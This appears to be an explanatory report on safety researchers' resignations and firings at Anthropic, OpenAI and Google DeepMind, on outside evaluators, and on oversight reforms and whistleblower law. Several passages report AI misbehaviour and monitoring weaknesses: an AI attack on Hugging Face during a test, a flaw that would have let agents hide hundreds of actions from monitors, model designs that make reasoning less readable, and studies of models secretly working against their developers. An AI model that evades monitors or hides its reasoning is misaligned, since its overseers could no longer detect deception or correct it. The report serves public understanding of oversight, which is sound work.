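He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, which answers the suspicion that his warning was advertising. He still owns equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but he criticised both companies, and the slowdown he wants could reduce the value of that equity.

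Coxon was fairly hopeful that American companies could agree to control the pace of development, because warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He ended his thread by asking researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

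### The response from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and, in the same post, estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were "not clearly on track to", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. His colleague Samuel Marks agreed and said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

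The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he pointed out that former employees had made such claims before, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and ran the research that was supposed to solve the problem.

Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more informative than his probability, which is a guess, because he knows what his own team has and hasn't worked out. His figure also only partly supports Coxon, who wrote that AI developers believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over that time, only about 3 or 4 percentage points would fall before the end of this decade. He may think the danger comes sooner than that, but he didn't say so.

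Hubinger and Marks were giving their own views. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which quoted the company's recent promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic had paused some evaluations that summer while it added monitoring and guardrails, which is modest evidence that it meant the promise.

However, the promise doesn't rebut Coxon's forecast that competition will make it harder and harder to keep. Mint drew the same conclusion from his interview. A better test would be whether Anthropic holds back a finished model because of a safety problem while a rival releases a comparable one.

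### Do executives soften what they say in public?

Coxon didn't name any of the executives he accused of sounding calmer in the press than in private. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't fit the description well. By 2024 he had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, which is about as alarming as anything Hubinger wrote. In July 2026 he and his co-founder Jared Kaplan signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it too. A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

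But the wording of the July statement gives Coxon some support. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. A reader could not tell from this that some of them feared human extinction. The wording may be mild only so that many people from competing companies would sign it, but the effect on the public may be much the same.

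Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns of an existential threat, is a more formal test. Under US securities law, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves out one it should have included. Executives who privately expected a disaster would therefore have taken a legal risk by leaving it out.

That liability also makes the warnings harder to interpret. A company's lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, however unlikely, because it is harder to sue a company over a risk it disclosed. The 94 pages of warnings that NDTV reported cover risks of every kind, so the page count doesn't show how much space Anthropic gave to extinction. A company can also disclose that something might happen without revealing how likely its executives think it is.

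The prospectus therefore rules out the strongest version of Coxon's charge, that Anthropic hides the danger altogether. He may still be right about the degree of fear. Axios' journalists wrote that the dozens of people they had spoken to inside the AI companies over several months sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". This supports what Coxon said about private conversations, but it doesn't show that the same people were calmer in public.

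### Does admitting the danger justify continuing?

The more openly Anthropic's staff describe the danger, the harder it is for them to explain why they are still building the technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that lawmakers, investors and the public were now also asking why they are still building it.

According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff answer that no rival would be as careful. This is a serious argument, and it works under some assumptions. Suppose, for example, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a less careful company wins the race and 10% if Anthropic wins. If Anthropic stays out, the risk is 20%, but if it competes with a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk falls to about 17%.

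Now suppose that one more strong competitor makes every company hurry, raising both risks by a quarter, to 25% and 12.5%. If Anthropic's chance of winning stays the same, its participation brings the overall risk to about 21%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out. So the argument depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the other companies, as well as on how careful it is.

An industry-wide slowdown could matter more than either choice. If extra time for safety research halved the original risks, the overall risk with Anthropic in the race would be about 8%. Coxon mainly objects that the company treats the race as inevitable before anyone has seriously tried to stop it. He wrote that people should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists before they try to rush alignment research instead.

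Turner accepts part of Anthropic's argument, although he thinks the company should slow down more on its own. He asked NDTV how long it would take, if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped altogether, until "the next company comes that doesn't think they should slow down", and suggested Meta, DeepSeek or Elon Musk's company. He proposes coordination, first within the United States and then with China. Coxon and Turner both think one company's restraint would not be enough, but neither accepts this as an excuse for racing.

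### Turner's campaign inside Google

Reports differ on when Turner left Google DeepMind. The note at the end of his essay for Transformer gives the date as June 9, 2026. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) is dated July 15, the day he published a longer account on his website. NDTV correctly reported that he quit in June, but its summary also placed the Pentagon deal in June. News of the deal came out on April 27, and the Pentagon confirmed it in early May.

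In January 2026, officers from the Department of Homeland Security killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and this was his first objection. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how his campaign widened in February, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. This worried him because the law did not forbid autonomous weapons or much of the surveillance that AI makes possible, and he feared that Google would agree.

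Turner decided that Google could ignore a hundred engineers but not Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had publicly opposed both uses. Within a day or two, he collected about 250 signatures from Google's AI researchers for a petition asking Dean to fight for them. He also signed a separate letter in April, in which about 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified work.

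Dean did take one public step, signing a legal brief that supported Anthropic in its court challenge to the Pentagon. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 people from DeepMind who signed it. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, so the campaign had some effect even though it failed to stop the deal.

Turner also spent part of his holiday writing 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. They would have banned targeting without human control and mass profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would have chosen a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. To make the proposal acceptable to Google's cloud business, Turner gave the business two of the seats and limited any delay to ten days. He says a leading expert on military law called the proposal "actually pretty good".

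Over lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1, Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner sent it to them, but neither answered until he reminded them. One then referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he wouldn't hear back for months.

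Turner warned two senior staff, whom he identified to the New York City Council as Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, that Google might not have months, because the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July 8 to accept its terms. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. Neither replied, and Google signed within weeks. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

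Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas. Hassabis was at least willing to have the proposal read. But Turner's account is far more detailed, and a company that took his ideas seriously would probably have finished evaluating them before it signed.

### What the contract allows

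Turner wrote that Google had handed over its AI "without restrictions against killer robots or mass AI spying". This is slightly too strong, because Google and the Pentagon state in the contract that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Free Press Journal's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* reports that they also agreed that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner's practical point therefore stands, because Google has no power to enforce the stated limit.

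Google had replied to critics in May that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that these commitments aren't binding. His objection is about what happens if the military doesn't do what Google says it wants.

Most of his complaint concerns weapons and surveillance, but he also thinks the deal increases the risk of losing control of AI. He expects that any credible argument for the safety of DeepMind's models will rely heavily on people reading the chain of thought for signs of deception. He believes that for classified work, Google's models will run in military data centres with no connection back to Google. Unless the military trains its own people to read the chain of thought, nobody will be checking whether a model is deceiving its users, even though it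 might reach important decision-makers and infrastructure.

He acknowledges that he is partly guessing here, because he has not seen how Google delivers the system. The military could also solve the problem by training its own monitors, perhaps with help from the government's AI testing centre.

### Do Google's principles bind it?

Google and DeepMind made several commitments before the deal, and Turner thinks they broke them one after another.

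| Date | Commitment or change |
|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind's founders sell the company to Google on the condition, as Hassabis described it, that nobody uses its technology for military or intelligence purposes |
| 2018 | DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2018 | Google publishes AI principles that rule out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms |
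| February 2025 | Google removes both prohibitions from its principles |
| April 2026 | Google signs the Pentagon contract |

That record makes Hassabis' claim that nothing had changed hard to defend. He could say that the company still weighs benefits against harms, which is roughly the test Google now applies. Turner argued that such a test isn't a principle, since "one cannot violate a 'principle' of 'I'll decide when I see it.'" He also asked how Google could weigh the harms of a use that the military doesn't have to tell it about.

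The case is less clear on the 2018 pledge. A signatory who stayed at Google could argue that selling a general-purpose model is different from supporting autonomous weapons, and nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon uses Google's model in such weapons. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He is right that a company can't show it is keeping such a pledge if it has given up the means of checking.

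Google's review process can still stop some projects. Turner acknowledges that the company withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers know what they are judging in a drone contract because its military purpose is obvious, but they have much less to examine in an agreement that covers all lawful uses.

Hassabis told his biographer that he had once wanted safety arrangements that didn't depend on trusting people, but had decided that a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up was more useful. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner objects that an executive faces the same pressure as a board member and is also influenced by company shares and friendships with colleagues. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but sees no binding term in the contract that would show it.

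Refusing had already hurt Anthropic. According to Fortune, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would probably have rejected his proposal, but says Google could then have walked away. He thinks a second large company's refusal might have encouraged others to refuse too.

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Dean left Google in August to start a company. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, though he admitted that nothing public showed Dean had left because of the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned over the deal and said management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who left in October, had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. She told Biddle that she could no longer work for a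 company that was going to help kill people.

Turner concluded that society can't rely on ethical people inside companies to stand firm, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. His own 25-page proposal would still have let Pichai overrule the review body, but it would have required Google to tell its AI staff about it in a yearly report.

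## Can safety staff work freely with outside evaluators?

Turner wanted independent auditors because he no longer relied on executives to restrain themselves. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered something close to this on September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. That day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026): outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

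Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit METR test their most capable internal models, with access to the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But an outsider who has a model for a few weeks can test only for problems someone thinks to look for. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, sees how it trains and monitors its models, and can ask the staff what worries them.

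### What Anthropic gave METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. METR could examine that material and publish its conclusions.

Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may object to in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues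 who work on alignment risks.

These terms are generous, but so far they apply only to METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. That comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, while banks can't choose their inspectors.

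Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of its models). Withholding the first two hinders a safety evaluator little. Architecture matters more, because it can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in words that people can read. METR can still read an existing model's chain of thought, but it may not learn that Anthropic is planning a model with less readable reasoning until the company has built it.

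### What OpenAI allowed in the summer

OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research access twice before Altman made his promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI originally allowed two METR employees and a Redwood researcher two days on site. It then invited them back twice, bringing the total to the six days that Kokotajlo later complained about to the Senate. The three evaluators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than human researchers'.

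The other exercise ran from July 21 to August 11 and covered OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

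That result is a good argument for letting in outside evaluators, but the public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

### From monitoring research to dismissal

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper with Jasmine Wang and researchers from several companies. They argued that developers should preserve their ability to monitor models' chain of thought. Balesni feared that companies would make models "much better at thinking inside their heads". Hindustan Times republished the Wall Street Journal's account of what happened next.

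In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel at OpenAI that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

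Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' records. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

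Both men therefore had a work-related reason to talk to Greenblatt, who was examining OpenAI's agents while campaigning against a type of model that OpenAI might want to build. This helps explain why the company later suspected a leak, though it isn't evidence of one.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began an internal investigation into the leak.

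OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving The Information anything confidential.

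### The two accounts

The researchers gave their side on October 8 in an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being The Information's source and said they didn't know who was. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. The table leaves out Wang because OpenAI gave her a different reason.

| Question | OpenAI | Korbak and Balesni |
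|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke policies on sensitive information, in a "significant breach of trust" | Korbak believes it was for warning that monitoring was getting harder; Balesni says it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests |
| Did they leak secrets? | The October 9 statement doesn't mention The Information's story | They never shared confidential material outside the company |
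| Did Signal matter? | OpenAI had not approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Leaders cited their disappearing messages; Korbak calls these a basic security practice |
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | No, OpenAI was still developing policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while it was under way |
| Did OpenAI explain itself? | It generally keeps employment matters private | Only orally; Korbak says he heard no details of what he had said, or when |

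Nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, investigated the leak, examined the phones and dismissed all three researchers at once. Almost everything else depends on evidence that OpenAI has not published.

The disagreement about the rules would be the easiest to settle, since OpenAI could publish the policies that applied in August and mark the ones it says the researchers broke. Both sides may be partly right, because a company can have a clear general policy on secrets but no settled rule about what to tell an outside investigator after an unprecedented incident.

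OpenAI also said the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. That could be serious, but the researchers can't answer the allegation without knowing what it is. They mentioned rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and said OpenAI had never raised this with them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni invited the company to write to him with any specific concern, and predicted that it wouldn't, because he considered the firings "pretextual".

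The order of events gives OpenAI some support. A damaging news story is an ordinary reason to look for a leak, and it explains the phone inspections even if OpenAI had no wish to silence critics. But OpenAI's statement did not say that the investigators had found the source. If they hadn't, the company dismissed the researchers over other conduct discovered during the search, and an employer who wanted to get rid of outspoken staff could do the same. The disappearing messages make this harder to resolve, because they might have cleared Korbak and Balesni or confirmed the suspicion.

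The dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI had a good reason for them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has a stake in the matter, but staff who are afraid are unlikely to say so under their own names. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate, forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

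### Jasmine Wang's case

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She says she couldn't remove it herself, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own.

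In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access and did not show anyone the contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not say what the problem was.

OpenAI should have records that would test much of this. They would show whether she made her first request to IT nearly a year before the dismissal, as she says, and whether she sent the message to the executive. The email logs would be less conclusive, because someone going through her own mail in a mixed inbox could repeatedly open an executive's messages without meaning to.

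Her dismissal is weaker evidence than the other two that OpenAI punishes contact with evaluators, because neither side says she lost her job over such contact. But she had openly supported slower development, and in a post quoted by The Indian Express she wrote, "Raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next."

### What the open letter asked for

Korbak and colleagues ended their letter with three recommendations:

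- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and neither OpenAI nor its rivals should go ahead with developments that reduce this ability while they depend on it for safety.
- It should let safety researchers keep talking openly with outside experts, and state clearly how they may do so, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

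OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with evaluators and agreed that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. This is weaker than the letter's request, because OpenAI could wait for an industry-wide agreement before limiting its own designs. On the last point, it said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations, but it did not state what they were allowed to share.

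### What OpenAI offered in November

On November 16, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Redwood was not among them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the access the company agrees to. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

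The terms for Apollo, a research group that Balesni helped found, are the most detailed. Six of its people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may redact confidential information but not a finding it merely dislikes. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which improves on the summer's terms.

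The rules on talking to staff are much stricter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

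Requiring confirmation could help keep evaluators from publishing employees' mistakes or gossip, but an employee outside the approved group can't discuss a problem in any depth without the company finding out. In October METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She wants these conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to the tools and models that matter most for checking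 its safety claims.

Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He makes a partial exception for Goodfire, whose work looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. The company's own description supports him, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings.

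OpenAI has therefore kept its promise to bring evaluators in, but it has not yet given them employee-like access, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to colleagues. OpenAI did not drop METR, which was the dismissed researchers' worst fear, but METR's work is narrower than METR wanted. It would be unfair to blame the dismissals alone for the narrower scope, because Glaese was already restricting what outsiders could see during the summer.

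### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment team member and ally of Sutskever, along with Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

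In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a document of his own ideas about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything he considered sensitive. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that a memo on weak security he had shared with board members had angered OpenAI and was a major reason for his dismissal. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

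His account closely resembles Balesni's. Each man removed what he thought was secret from a document about safety, sent it to an outside researcher and believed that the company's customs allowed this. OpenAI investigated and dismissed both men, and denied that their safety concerns were the reason. The two accounts suggest that in more than two years OpenAI had not made the rule clear enough for its safety staff to know when they were breaking it. They don't prove that OpenAI uses leak investigations against critics, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do and so have more chances to break a rule.

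Aschenbrenner chose to ask outsiders for comments, but OpenAI had made Korbak responsible for talking to METR, so he could hardly avoid deciding what to tell it.

### Why staff need written rules

Even an evaluator who works inside the company depends on employees to explain which records matter. Employees may be dismissed for sharing too much but face no obvious penalty for sharing too little. Suppose each conversation with an evaluator carries a 1% chance that the company will later treat it as a breach. A researcher who has 50 such conversations runs about a 39% risk that at least one will be treated that way, so it is sensible to have fewer of them.

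The companies do have designs worth billions of dollars to protect, and a careless evaluator could leak one to a rival as easily as a careless employee could. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Written rules would help with both problems by telling honest staff what they may say and making real leaks easier to punish. Under Anthropic's rule, staff should share information with METR unless the subject is on a short list of exceptions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo instead use a list of approved people. That rule is also clear, but it gives an employee who isn't on the list no private way to report a problem.

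The dismissals show that such rules also need to cover messaging and document approval. OpenAI could provide an approved messaging channel that keeps records, so that nobody has to use Signal and investigators can later read the messages. It could also name someone to decide quickly, and in writing, whether a document is safe to send. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed the sensitive details before he shared anything. If he had written approval for each document, OpenAI would have to show that he had gone beyond it.

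Even then, staff would find it hard to discuss model architecture with outside evaluators. Anthropic's exception would stop its staff from telling METR about a planned design that hides a model's reasoning. Korbak and Balesni were trying to prevent this kind of development. A company could keep the design secret and still let its staff tell evaluators how much of the model's reasoning people would be able to read.

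## What did the companies and lawmakers change afterwards?

Several lasting changes followed the resignations. Most recently, OpenAI brought in outside evaluators. It also gave a board committee power over releases, closed or merged several safety teams, and brought back two people who had left. California passed a law protecting some AI staff who report dangers, and Congress considered a broader one.

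### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, eleven days after Leike explained his resignation. Directors Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman led it, and they had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and recommend improvements. Altman was therefore helping to judge a complaint about his own management, since Leike had accused OpenAI's leaders of putting products first.

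OpenAI fixed this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The company said the committee could delay a release until satisfied about its safety. Two years later, the committee had the final say on whether OpenAI released new models such as Astra, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*.

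Someone other than the chief executive can therefore refuse a launch, which is an improvement on the May 2024 arrangement. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and a veto over releases doesn't stop a model from causing damage before anyone proposes to release it.

The committee also needs to know what the company is doing. Helen Toner, the former director, said in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that she learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She said the board wasn't getting the information it needed to supervise the company. She was describing the old board, but a committee without Altman could have the same problem if it relies on him and his staff for information.

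Toner objects to any plan that works only if executives are trustworthy. In September 2026 she applied this objection to the whole industry, in an interview WBOI published as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She said every company says it wants to develop AI safely, but leaders with "a competitor breathing down their neck" may not weigh the risks as the public would. She thought OpenAI was right to delay its latest model. She wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

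There is little public evidence of how the committee has used its power. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Cadena 3 reported on the committee, and OpenAI had not answered a request for his views. OpenAI's September 2026 decision to delay its latest model would be good evidence if records showed that the committee had insisted on the delay. OpenAI could also publish a list of the launches the committee has delayed, with the reasons for each delay.

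### Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee in September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that the Superalignment team expected to fail on much smarter models. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, as Raj (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Observing that board should help with the problem Toner described, because he can hear what managers tell its directors.

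Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. OpenAI gave a seat on its main safety body to someone who publicly agrees with much of what the departing researchers say. He has the technical knowledge to question the company's staff closely, but he is only one member of a committee.

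He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment isn't yet evidence that OpenAI has become safer. He listed things a developer could do alone, such as slowing development when necessary and publishing evidence about its risks and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI does these things while he is on the committee.

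Christiano also advises the US government on AI. Cadena 3 reports that he will keep that role after the appointment but withdraw from matters involving OpenAI and from model evaluations. This limits the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with some of the work he knows best.

A month later, David Robinson said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that OpenAI needed far more "safety and rigor and redundancy" than it had a few months earlier, and was "really not in the right ballpark". The committee had existed for more than two years by then, so his judgement suggests that it had not been enough. It is weak evidence about Christiano, who had been there for less than a month when Robinson resigned.

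### The safety teams and Madry's return

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. In September 2024 it had set up a Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission to its staff and the public. It disbanded that team in February 2026, moved the members to other work and made the team's leader the company's "chief futurist".

These closures didn't address the departing researchers' complaints. Rosie Campbell, who resigned after OpenAI dissolved her team, included the closures in hers. OpenAI may still have as many people working on safety as before, but on other teams, where they may have more influence on the models. Figures for safety staff and their compute before and after each closure would show whether the work continued.

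In mid-2024, OpenAI moved the head of Preparedness, its team that tests for catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning, Infobae reported. Aleksander Madry had led the team since 2023. He left the company in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy.

On October 19, 2026, Madry announced he was returning to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He said he had left because he thought making AI more useful was the most important thing to work on, but "we've since entered a different regime of AI progress". Pachocki said they would study the pace of progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy and the industry's. Altman called the safety and security challenges "immense" in a post that La Nación (2026) reproduced.

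Kokotajlo, Coxon and Robinson all want AI companies to slow down or plan more carefully, so the subject of Madry's new work is close to their main complaint. But neither Madry nor Pachocki mentioned a formal title for him in their posts, or said whether he could delay a training run. The appointment will answer the complaint if Madry's work leads OpenAI to change its schedule, though for now it is another arrangement that depends on particular people.

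### How OpenAI handles concerns

In 2024 OpenAI also published a policy on raising concerns, to go with its anonymous hotline. The policy and the release of former staff from their exit agreements made it safer, in principle, to criticise the company. To judge whether the policy works, outsiders would need to know how many people have used the hotline, what OpenAI did about their reports and what happened to the people who made them.

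An anonymous hotline can't protect people who object openly at work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

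As with the three researchers dismissed in October, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety, and outsiders can't tell whether it was the real one. The law can help by setting out who has to prove what.

### Whom California's SB 53 protects

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct to the authorities or their managers. SB 53 makes more conduct illegal and also protects some reports about conduct that is still legal.

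SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it protects any employee in California who reports a breach of the law. Developers can still rewrite the framework, but they must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Saunders and Kokotajlo had complained that OpenAI broke its own safety rules, and doing so can now break the law.

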